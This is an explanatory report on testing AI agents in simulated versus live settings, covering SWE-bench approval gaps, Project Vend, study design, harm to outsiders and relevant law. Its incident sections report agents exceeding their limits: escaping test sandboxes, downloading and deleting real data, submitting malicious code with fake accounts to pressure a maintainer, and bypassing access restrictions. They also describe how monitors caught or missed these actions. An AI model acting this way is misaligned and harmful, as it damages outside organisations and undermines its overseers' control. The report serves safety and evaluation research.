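The same problems arise for agents that write software. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from open-source projects, and a task counts as solved if the agent's change passes automated tests. But a real project accepts a change only if a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, agrees to merge it.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares passing SWE-bench with getting maintainers' approval. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided every model's approval rate by 0.68. For example, a raw rate of 34% would become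 an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, approval rates were still about 24 percentage points below the automated test pass rates, compared with about 35 points without it. The 68% is uncertain because it comes from so few changes. If the true figure were 55%, the adjusted gap would be roughly 17 points, and if it were 81%, about 30. In all of these cases, the tests overstated the models' success.

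This is cleaner evidence than most of the web comparisons, because the tests and the maintainers judged the same changes. But it shows the effect of changing the judge, not of moving to a live setting. The maintainers reviewed changes for old issues in a private copy of each project, and the agents couldn't respond to their comments, as a human programmer usually can. METR thinks that better instructions or feedback could fix many of the shortcomings.

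In the same study, more of the code changes by Claude Opus 4 passed the tests than those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers approved hardly any more of them. Many of the additional passes had poor code quality, for example because they didn't follow the project's conventions. Across all the models, approval rates seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. That difference is much less certain, and it falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counts only the leading model of each period.

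Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that programmers often write tests for one particular fix, so the tests can reject other correct solutions. METR found this in only 1 of the 27 problems it checked, so overly strict tests don't seem to explain much here, but they could matter more in other benchmarks.

The newest model in METR's study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and the gap may have changed since then. In June 2026, Cognition released FrontierCode, a benchmark that grades code changes by maintainers' criteria. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the benchmark's hardest section, 13.4%. FrontierCode's tasks differ from METR's, so this score doesn't show whether the gap has grown or shrunk.

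An agent with a low approval rate may still be useful to a programmer who can correct its work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes data suggesting that recent models speed up experienced developers, whereas models from early 2025 slowed them down. METR no longer considers the experiment behind this data reliable, partly because some developers declined to take part, and it thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the data showed.

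### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has had them run both a simulated business and a real one. Its Vending-Bench measures how much money a model makes running a simulated vending machine. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the real business, a small shop that the two companies set up in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month, researching products, setting prices and emailing Andon Labs' staff when the shop needed restocking.

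In Vending-Bench, some models build up substantial wealth over a simulated year, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026). But Project Vend's real shop lost money. Anthropic later said that employees had persuaded the agent to sell goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. The agent also once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

The contrast reveals a cause of failure that the simulation missed. Customers talked the real shop's agent into discounts, which was one of the shop's most expensive problems. That couldn't happen in the original Vending-Bench, where a formula determines how many items sell at each price. Adding simulated customers would help, but the airline experiments suggest that they might be easier to deal with than Anthropic's employees. The contrast doesn't show how much the simulation overstates success, because the length of the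 test, the stock and the customers all differed.

In the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave the shop a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and an AI manager called Seymour Cash. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. IntuitionLabs points out that the changes were made at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each one helped. The result therefore can't show whether a model that does better in Vending-Bench also runs a real shop better.

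The project has since grown into AI-run stores and cafes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*), which give Andon Labs more chances to see how agents fail with real customers. Andon Labs could test whether the simulation ranks models correctly by having several models take turns running the same shop, with the same starting money and tools, and comparing their profits with their Vending-Bench scores.

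### A matched study

None of these studies clearly keeps the tasks, agents, harness and judge the same while changing only the setting. A study that did so could test all four kinds of transfer.

For restaurant bookings, the researchers could get permission from several booking sites and build a replica of each. Just before a test, they would copy the current restaurants, prices and available tables into the replica. Each agent would attempt the same booking on the live site and its replica at about the same time, in random order, from the same region and with the same kind of browser.

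The harness would block the final request in both settings. Otherwise the agent would receive a confirmation only in the replica, and the judge would have more evidence about replica runs than live ones. The judge would see the captured request and the screenshots, but not the web address or anything else that revealed the setting.

Eight or more agents would give a much better test of rankings than three, especially if several were close in ability. The researchers should also include pairs of agents that differ in only one respect, such as the same agent before and after training. People would sort failures from the sandbox and the live sites into the same categories, and the researchers would report results with and without blocked runs.

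They would also need to repeat the live test, because a replica can't predict a live score that changes at random from week to week. If r is the true correlation between the agents' abilities in the two settings, the correlation that the researchers observe will be about

r × √(r_S × r_L)

where r_S is the correlation between two rounds of the replica test and r_L is the correlation between two rounds of the live test. If r_S is 0.95 and r_L is 0.70, even a perfect replica would show a correlation of only about 0.82. Without the repeated rounds, the researchers might blame the replica for noise in the live test.

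Small differences in the benefit of training would be the hardest to measure. Write S₁ and S₂ for an agent's success rates in the replica before and after training, and L₁ and L₂ for its live rates. The quantity of interest is

(L₂ − L₁) − (S₂ − S₁)

which combines the noise from four success rates. If each rate is around 60% and all runs are independent, the researchers need about 3,000 runs for each rate to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five points. Running the same tasks in all four conditions should reduce this number, but a few hundred runs would still reveal only large differences.

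A smaller study could have eight agents attempt 300 tasks three times each, both on live sites and in replicas, for a total of 14,400 runs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports a cost of $171 for GPT-5 to attempt 300 live tasks once. The model fees would be about $8,000 at that price, or about $108,000 at ClawBench's highest cost per task. Building the replicas and judging the runs would cost extra.

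If the agents scored differently on the live sites and the replicas, the researchers could add live-site features, such as a pop-up, a slow calendar or a bot check, to the replicas one at a time and rerun the agents after each addition. A feature would be worth including in future replicas if it brought the replica scores closer to the live ones and made the agents fail for the same reasons as on the live sites.

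## Harm to people and systems outside the test

If eight agents each attempted 300 live tasks three times, they would make 7,200 runs on other people's websites. The owners, staff and customers of those sites haven't agreed to take part. Blocking an agent's final request protects some of them, but the agent can affect people well before it presses "Confirm".

| Who is affected | What can happen | Does blocking the final request prevent it? |
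|---|---|---|
| Site owner | Extra traffic, false security alarms and misleading visitor statistics | No |
| Staff | A restaurant keeps a table for nobody, or a recruiter reads a false application | Yes, if the block works |
| Other customers | They can't book the last table while the agent fills in the form | No, if the site holds a table as soon as someone selects it |
| Advertisers | They pay for an agent's click | No |
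| People whose data the agent reads | Their names, messages or phone numbers end up in the test's recordings | No |

Each of these harms is usually small, but testers repeat their runs. If each of 1,000 runs included one click on an advertisement, at $2 per click, advertisers would lose $2,000. Harm to privacy is harder to reverse. A recording that lets other researchers check whether an agent chose the right flat may also contain the landlord's phone number. A customer who lets a tester use her mailbox cannot consent for the people who wrote to her.

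### The incidents of 2026

The best-documented harm to outsiders comes from cybersecurity tests, in which agents practise attacks and testers often switch off safeguards that the public versions have. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The models also hacked four other services, which Fortune (2026) does not name.

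The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that models gained access to three real organisations' systems in six of those runs. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake.

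In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another incident, software that Claude Mythos 5 had published online ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One belonged to a security company the model had no prior information about, and the model then entered that company's database. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one.

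Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that average is a poor guide to the danger of any particular test, because all six runs took place in environments built by the same outside partner and four were attempts at the same exercise. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts the review had missed. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training, and found no other case as severe.

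The organisations could do little to protect themselves because they didn't know about the incidents. When Anthropic contacted them on 27 July, the two it could reach at first had not noticed anything. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, so a company may have gone about three months without a chance to secure its systems or warn its customers. For the January incident, the delay was at least six months.

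### Live by mistake and live by design

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave the agents internet access because real attackers have it. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, explains that the institute tests models under permissive conditions to learn what an attacker could do with them.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports that nine of the ten runs were among the 43 made by Mythos 5. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's actions included registering accounts with outside companies.

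AISI (2026) found that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. AISI says the attempt caused no real-world harm, though anyone who reviewed the code or answered the fake accounts lost time.

Testers who know that a test is live can list the permitted sites, watch the traffic as it happens and tell the agent that other people are real. They take none of these precautions if they leave a connection open by mistake, and they may also give the agent false information, as Anthropic's testers did. AISI could have prepared but did too little. Out-Law, a law firm's news service, reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet.

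Knowing about the connection may have helped AISI respond. It noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, stopped the tests and published its report a week later. By 1 October it had resumed most of its evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes it made before resuming: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during each run, and a review of how it designs its tests.

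### Two decisions in October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less dramatic behaviour, closer to what a booking agent might do wrong. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. In other cases it ran commands on a server or got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

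Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

*OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the same day, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In August, Anthropic had already set rules for outside partners that run cybersecurity tests. Those rules deny internet access by default but allow exceptions.

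Two weeks later, on 23 October, OpenAI announced that its frontier (most advanced) models would now search and browse a cached copy of the web during training. In September, one of its models had got online during a training run, and OpenAI had paused its most advanced training for 11 days. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, also presents the decision as a response to a series of incidents.

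OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the original announcement, also describes stronger containment for evaluations. But the rule Constantin reports, which keeps models off the live web until better safeguards exist, applies to training. Neither company's decision stops customers' agents from using real websites.

Neither company appears to have reversed its decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, still lists sandboxed environments as the way the company contains models during research.

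### Whether going offline makes agents safer

Taking agents off the live web reduces the number of chances to harm outsiders. The expected number of harmful runs is

N × a × h

where N is the number of runs, a is the chance that a run reaches the outside world, and h is the chance that a run with such access affects an outsider. In AISI's test, a was 1 by design and h was 10/122, or about 8%. At that rate, 1,000 runs would affect outsiders about 82 times. If isolation failed in only one run in a thousand, the expected number would fall to about 0.08.

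The 8% comes from hacking exercises with safeguards off, so it is probably far too high for an agent that books tables. The calculation also assumes that h stays the same, but an agent that breaks out of a sealed environment may be more likely to do harm than one that has ordinary internet access.

The isolation also has to work. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended, but in July OpenAI's models broke out of an environment that was meant to be isolated. OpenAI has since had its strongest models attack the new training setup, using hundreds of billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). According to Constantin, the models found real flaws but no easy way to escape without OpenAI's monitors noticing. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about.

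Testing offline also takes engineering work. A cached restaurant page shows the tables that were free when someone saved it, and it can't take a booking. Developers therefore need replicas to test actions that change data, such as bookings, and people have to spend many hours checking the replicas. OpenAI currently can't isolate its tests completely, because they need some outside connections to run and to let staff monitor them.

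A more serious objection is that developers may not see how an agent misbehaves on the real web until customers are using it. Anthropic's own incidents support this worry. An accident on the live internet revealed the problem, after pre-release tests had shown no sign of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic says it had never tested an agent on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

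But once Anthropic knew what to look for, it could reproduce the behaviour in a simulation, where Mythos 5 committed severely harmful acts in most runs. The earlier tests had lacked the right scenario, which could be built without a live connection. Live access helps testers find scenarios that nobody has thought of, which they can then test in replicas. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a model's invalid claims about being in a simulation can still make the results hard to interpret.

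The case for using replicas is stronger in training than in evaluation. Mistakes on the live web are more likely during training because it usually involves far more runs and, as OpenAI notes, models in development may not have finished their safety training. Agents can also learn useful skills offline, as the model trained on WebHarbor's replicas did, although Anthropic suspects that training in simulations makes models more likely to mistake real sites for fake ones. Removing the live web loses more information in an evaluation, which has to predict what an agent will do in use.

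The case for keeping unfinished models offline during training is therefore stronger than the case for ending all live evaluations. Before release, a developer could still run a small live test of the finished agent, with its safeguards on and its actions limited to a few sites. In July, Anthropic called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access adds against its risks.

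### What testers owe to people who never agreed

Researchers have faced this problem before. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report, which adapts the ethics of medical and behavioural research into four principles for research on computers and networks.

Respect for persons means letting people decide whether to take part, usually by asking for informed consent. The Menlo Report also asks researchers to consider people who aren't subjects of a study but may be affected by it, such as the restaurant's staff. Beneficence means weighing likely harms against benefits, reducing the harms and planning how to repair them. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits fairly, so a tester shouldn't send all its false bookings to small restaurants just because they have weak defences against bots. Respect for law and public interest means obeying the law, being open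 about methods and being accountable for results.

These principles don't require consent for every page view. An agent that reads a few public pages at a normal pace puts almost no burden on anyone, and asking every site would be impractical. A false job application is different because a person has to deal with it.

The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit shows that a realistic test can treat people badly. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posed as people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers used a model to guess the other user's age, gender and politics from past posts. They also falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent.

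The researchers argued that people would have responded differently if they had known, and that AI's persuasive power was important enough to study this way. They had also read each comment before posting it. Both points matter for beneficence, because AI manipulation could do great harm and human review can catch the worst comments. But the experiment clearly failed on respect for persons. It also broke the forum's rules, and the researchers told the moderators only afterwards. The university's ethics committee had given them non-binding advice to follow the platform's rules and inform participants as far as possible. After the users objected, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and the team decided not to publish.

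The researchers could have studied the question without deceiving anyone. OpenAI had already tested its models on past posts from the same forum by recruiting people to rate the models' replies alongside human ones, without posting anything. That method can't show how a real conversation would develop, but the researchers could have studied that with volunteers who agreed to talk to either a person or a model without knowing which.

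Researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether maintainers of Linux, the open-source operating system, would notice deliberate flaws. In August 2020, they used false identities to submit several small changes, some of which would have introduced security problems. They said they stopped the flawed changes before any entered the software, which limited the danger to Linux users. The university's ethics board decided that the study was not human research.

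That decision overlooked the maintainers, whose judgment the experiment tested and whose time it used. In April 2021, after the same research group had sent more faulty changes, a senior maintainer banned contributions from the whole university. Linux developers then rechecked 435 earlier contributions, most of which were sound. The burden fell partly on people at Minnesota who were not involved in the study, so the experiment also did poorly on justice. The researchers withdrew their paper and apologised.

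The researchers explained that they hadn't asked for permission because maintainers would then have been looking for the flawed changes. But they could have asked a few project leaders without telling the other reviewers, much as companies send their staff fake phishing emails after a manager approves the test.

Mythos 5 put a maintainer in a similar position in 2026, but AISI had not planned it. That makes AISI less blameworthy than researchers who chose to deceive someone. It also meant AISI couldn't have asked for the maintainer's consent beforehand, because nobody knew whom the agent would contact. If an agent can go anywhere on the internet, the tester can't get consent from everyone it might affect, so the tester has to limit where it can go.

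### Safeguards for a live test

The best protection is the site owner's permission, which can also make the test better. A booking company could add an invented restaurant that only the test accounts can see. The agent would use the real calendar and server without taking a table from a real restaurant. It could also press "Confirm" and get a reply, which it would not get if the request were blocked. The main drawback is that sites that agree may be easier for agents to use than most, especially if they turn off their bot defences for the test.

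A site owner can't consent on behalf of the site's users, so the tester should own the accounts on both sides of an exchange. If the task is to ask about a flat, the agent should message a landlord account that the tester controls, and the listing should be hidden from real renters. The tester should also remove other people's personal details from recordings before sharing them.

Rate limits protect sites and their customers from too many runs at once. In the study with eight agents and three attempts each, every restaurant task would get 24 live attempts. If the site held a table for ten minutes each time, one task would hold tables for a total of four hours. Starting all 24 attempts together could hold every free table in a small restaurant. Testers can spread the attempts over several days and still run two agents at about the same time for a fair comparison. They also need to limit the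 total number of attempts, because a recruiter would still receive 24 false applications even if they arrived slowly.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside partners that test its models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. Each prompt should list the permitted targets and actions. It should also state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because "You do not have internet access" becomes false if someone leaves a connection open. A booking test can use the same approach, but the harness should also block every site that isn't on the list, in case the agent ignores the instruction.

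Partners also have to check that each task can be completed, since an agent that can't finish may try another way, as some agents in ClawBench did by switching to other sites. Deliberately impossible tasks are useful for testing honesty, but they are safer on a replica.

A stop rule sets in advance what will end a run, such as a request to a site that isn't on the list or a second attempt to pay. Anthropic built a monitor for its own tests that blocks such an action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The rule should depend on the agent's actions, not its explanation of them. When Anthropic checked its monitors against the earlier incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the incidents. Others, which review the models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the setting as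 simulated.

Testers should stop the whole batch of runs after a serious breach. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, and if those runs were not simultaneous, stopping after the first would have prevented some of the damage. Testers should report stopped runs separately, as with runs that a site blocks, because the agent might have gone on to complete the task.

Even a careful test can go wrong, so testers need a record of every request and a way to contact each site. Anthropic told the affected organisations about the July incidents three days after identifying them. That is reasonably fast for an investigation but too slow for many false bookings, because a restaurant needs to know while it can still give the table to someone else.

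## What the law allows

A harmless test can still be illegal. An agent that reads a restaurant's opening hours puts almost no burden on the restaurant, but the tester may have agreed to terms that forbid automated visits. Separate laws cover visiting a site, reading network traffic, using customers' data and copying pages. Legislators wrote most of these laws before agents existed, and courts have decided very few cases about agents.

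### Visiting someone else's site

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Congress passed it in 1984 to punish hacking of government and financial computers, and in 1996 extended it to almost any computer on the internet. A person breaks it by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding her authorised access, and obtaining information as a result. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and a site owner can sue if its losses total at least $5,000 within a year.

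The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Court held that he hadn't broken the Act, because his job gave him access to the database, even though he used it for a corrupt purpose. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but it didn't decide whether a written rule is enough to bar access or whether that takes a technical barrier such as a password.

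Reading pages that are open to anyone without an account is probably not access "without authorization" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, took this view in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), where a company had collected public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The ruling was preliminary, and courts elsewhere in the country don't have to follow it.

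Testing an agent through a logged-in account is legally riskier than testing it on public pages. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act because it kept using Facebook accounts after Facebook had sent it a cease-and-desist letter, even though the accounts' owners had agreed. A tester who receives such a letter should therefore stop any test that uses an account. An automatic bot check is a less clear sign than a letter that the site has refused access, and courts have not settled whether getting past one on a public page breaks the Act.

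Agents in live tests often sign up under invented names, as ClawBench's agents did. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers planned to create fictitious employers and job seekers to test hiring sites for discrimination. A federal trial court held that they wouldn't commit a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by breaking the sites' terms. Since 2022, the Justice Department has also told prosecutors not to bring charges solely because someone created fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites. This policy doesn't stop a site from suing, and the department can change it.

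A small test on a live website may not cause enough loss for the owner to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2024 a Delaware jury found that Booking.com had broken the Act by having another company access part of Ryanair's website, but the judge overturned the verdict in January 2025 because Ryanair hadn't proved a loss of $5,000. However, the cost of staff time spent investigating and blocking an agent can count towards the $5,000, and a large company's engineers could reach that amount within days.

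### Amazon v. Perplexity

The closest case to a live agent test is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes a shopping agent called the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith (2026) explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the browser runs on the customer's computer and loads Amazon's pages. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on what to do next but never contact Amazon's servers.

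Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it didn't allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. It objected most to the Assistant not identifying itself as an agent, because identification would have let Amazon block it. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law.

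In March 2026 the trial court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' password-protected Amazon accounts while the case continued. It reasoned that Perplexity had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. It also accepted that Amazon had spent well over $5,000, including the cost of many hours of staff time on tools to detect and block Comet. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August.

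Smith reasoned that "access" means entering a computer system, and that the customer enters Amazon's system with the Assistant as her tool. Perplexity didn't enter it by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary customers into criminals for helping Perplexity, and they followed the principle that courts should interpret an ambiguous criminal law narrowly. Amazon argued that California's law is broader because it also covers someone who causes a computer to be accessed, but the court reached the same conclusion under that law.

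Amazon's evidence of harm was weak too. Amazon said the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, a harm the judges considered too abstract. It also cited security risks, but only one of its expert's examples involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to rule on agents under the Act. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had called the trial court's decision a "shockingly poor effort" and took the appeal ruling as agreement. The appeal judges were more restrained, limiting their decision to the evidence in this case and leaving open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds or if it controlled the Assistant more closely.

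Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. The August ruling therefore stands, but it concerned only the temporary order. The judges sent the case back to the trial court, where Amazon can still try to prove its claims with more evidence.

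The ruling protects a developer better when customers use its agent than when the developer tests it. Perplexity succeeded because its customers were the ones using the browser. In most live tests, the tester runs the browser, chooses the task and owns the account, so the tester accesses the site. The Ninth Circuit didn't decide whether the site has authorised that access. The ruling also doesn't clearly cover agents whose browser runs in the developer's data centre, because the developer's own computers then contact the site.

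### Terms of service and the UK's rules

Smith points out that Amazon can still regulate its store through its terms of service. The terms are a contract, so a tester who breaks them risks a lawsuit or a closed account even if the visit was not a crime.

hiQ learned this at the end of its dispute with LinkedIn. Its earlier victory concerned hacking law, but in November 2022 the trial court held that its data collection had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, as had the false accounts that its contractors had created. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

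A tester without an account may not have agreed to a site's terms. In *Meta Platforms v. Bright Data* (2024), a California court held that Facebook's and Instagram's terms didn't stop a company from collecting public data while logged out. Checking for free tables therefore carries much less legal risk if the agent stays logged out. If the agent has to create an account to make a booking, the tester should first check whether the terms ban automation or false details. For a few dozen runs, the site is more likely to close the account than to win large damages, because it would have to show what it had lost.

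British law could be stricter. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows that it is, even if the site loses no money. Since the offence covers causing any computer to act, a British court might care less than the Ninth Circuit did about whose machine contacted the shop. It is unsettled whether breaking a website's terms is enough to make access unauthorised, but a tester who has received a clear refusal would find it hard to deny knowing about it.

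The number of visits can matter as well. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent about five million emails to a former employer. He argued that anyone with a mail server consents to receiving email. The High Court ruled that this implied consent doesn't cover messages sent to disrupt the system. By the same reasoning, a restaurant that welcomes visitors to its site hasn't agreed to thousands of simultaneous test runs. Recklessly impairing a computer through unauthorised acts is a more serious offence under section 3 of the Act, with a maximum sentence of ten years.

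### Reading and altering traffic

A tester who puts a proxy between their own browser and a restaurant's site is reading their own messages and the site's replies, but using the same software to read a customer's messages can be a crime.

The federal Wiretap Act forbids intercepting the contents of electronic communications, but it allows interception by a party to the communication or with one party's prior consent. The tester is a party, so it doesn't need the other party's permission. The exception doesn't apply to someone who intercepts messages in order to commit a crime or another legal wrong, such as fraud.

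A company that wants to read its customers' traffic needs their consent to that specifically. In *In re Pharmatrak* (2003), drug companies had installed a tool to compare how people used their websites, and it also collected some visitors' names and medical details. The companies had agreed to the tool, but a federal appeals court held that they hadn't agreed to the collection of personal details. Likewise, a customer who agrees to let a company measure how fast its agent works hasn't agreed to let the company read her messages.

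The Wiretap Act applies only while a message is in transit. In *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002), the Ninth Circuit held that viewing a stored web page was not interception. If an agent opens an old email in a customer's mailbox, the legal questions are therefore more about access and privacy than about wiretapping.

Section 631 of California's Penal Code forbids reading messages in transit without the consent of everyone involved. Courts generally don't apply this rule to a party to the conversation, so it rarely prevents a tester from inspecting its own browser's requests. It matters more if an outside company reads the traffic. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had called several companies' customer service lines sued because Google's AI tool had listened to the calls. The trial court let the case proceed, partly because Google was able to use the calls to improve its own models.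 Other California judges consider whether the outside company actually used the data, so the law is unsettled. A tester can reduce the risk by running the proxy itself or by forbidding any contractor to reuse the traffic.

Another part of the same law applies to agents that talk to people. Section 632 forbids recording a confidential conversation unless everyone in it agrees. If an agent phones a restaurant in Los Angeles to book a table and the harness records the call, the recording may break this rule, because the restaurant's employee may reasonably expect that nobody is recording. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied the rule to calls that a firm's staff had recorded in Georgia, where one party's consent is enough. A tester therefore can't avoid the rule by working from another state. Victims can claim $5,000 per violation, so 300 secretly recorded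 calls could cost $1.5 million.

In the EU, Article 5(1) of the ePrivacy Directive requires member states to prohibit anyone other than the users from intercepting a communication without the users' consent. A tester inspecting its own browser counts as a user, but a developer reading a customer's chat with a restaurant does not, and may need consent from both the customer and the restaurant's employee. Article 5(3) also requires consent before a company reads information stored on someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service that person has requested. An agent may need to see a customer's calendar to book a table, but the developer doesn't need to keep a copy for next month's tests. The details of these rules vary by country.

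Altering traffic raises fewer problems when only the tester sees the result. Showing a changed price to a real customer could deceive her about what she is buying, and consumer law would probably apply even if she had agreed to let the company read her traffic.

### Using customers' data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including a restaurant booking and most chats with an agent. A company needs a legal basis to use this data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights don't outweigh. It may use the data only for the original purposes or compatible ones, and must not keep it longer than necessary. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

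In the *Digi* case (2022), the EU's Court of Justice applied data protection law to a test database. A Hungarian internet provider had copied customers' records into the database after a server fault, then forgotten to delete it. About a year and a half later, an ethical hacker gained access to the data of some 322,000 people. The court held that a company may reuse customer data to test for and correct faults if this is compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected. It found a close link between fixing the database and providing the service that customers had paid for. But keeping the copy after the tests had ended broke the rule limiting how long personal data may be stored.

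A company that replays last month's restaurant requests to check an updated agent can make a fairly similar argument. The argument is weaker if the company uses the requests to develop a different product, and weaker still if it publishes them as a benchmark. For any of these uses, it should remove names it doesn't need and set a date for deleting its copy of the requests.

An A/B test also affects what happens to the customer. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A choice between two restaurants is unlikely to have such effects, but a decision about who gets a job interview probably does.

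The GDPR can also protect people who never used the agent being tested. If a company in Paris records an agent's visit to a flat listing, for example, it has to justify keeping the landlord's name and phone number. A US university with no EU office might not have this duty, because it neither offers the landlord a service nor monitors her behaviour.

### Testing high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act adds stricter rules for "high-risk" systems. These include some systems for hiring, education or critical infrastructure, as well as AI in certain regulated products. An agent that sorts job applications for an employer is generally high-risk, but one that books restaurant tables is not.

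Most laboratory testing before release falls outside the Act, but testing in real-world conditions doesn't. The EU AI Act's *Article 60* lets a developer try a high-risk system on real people before putting it on the market, under these conditions among others:

- The developer writes a testing plan and sends it to the national authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires an explicit answer.
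- The developer registers the test in an EU database.
- The developer has an establishment or a legal representative in the EU.
- The test lasts no longer than it needs to, and at most six months. The developer can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why.
- The developer can reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

*Article 61*, the rule on consent reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers to get people's freely given, informed consent before including them in a test. Developers must explain the test's purpose and any inconvenience it may cause. People can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

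Suppose a company wants to test an agent that chooses six people to interview from 24 applications, as in one *AlphaEval* task. If the company tests it on invented applicants, or on old applications whose outcome can't change, Article 60 of the EU AI Act is unlikely to apply, although the GDPR still protects the past applicants' data. If the agent chooses among current applicants, they must agree to the test first, and a line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough.

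Article 60 covers systems that aren't yet on the market, so it is poorly suited to A/B tests of existing products. A small update to a released hiring agent probably falls under the ordinary rules for products in use. A major change might make it a new system that needs a fresh assessment, but it is unclear how large the change must be.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It extended Article 60 to AI in more kinds of regulated product and postponed several deadlines:

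| Rule | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world testing under Article 60 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox available in every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
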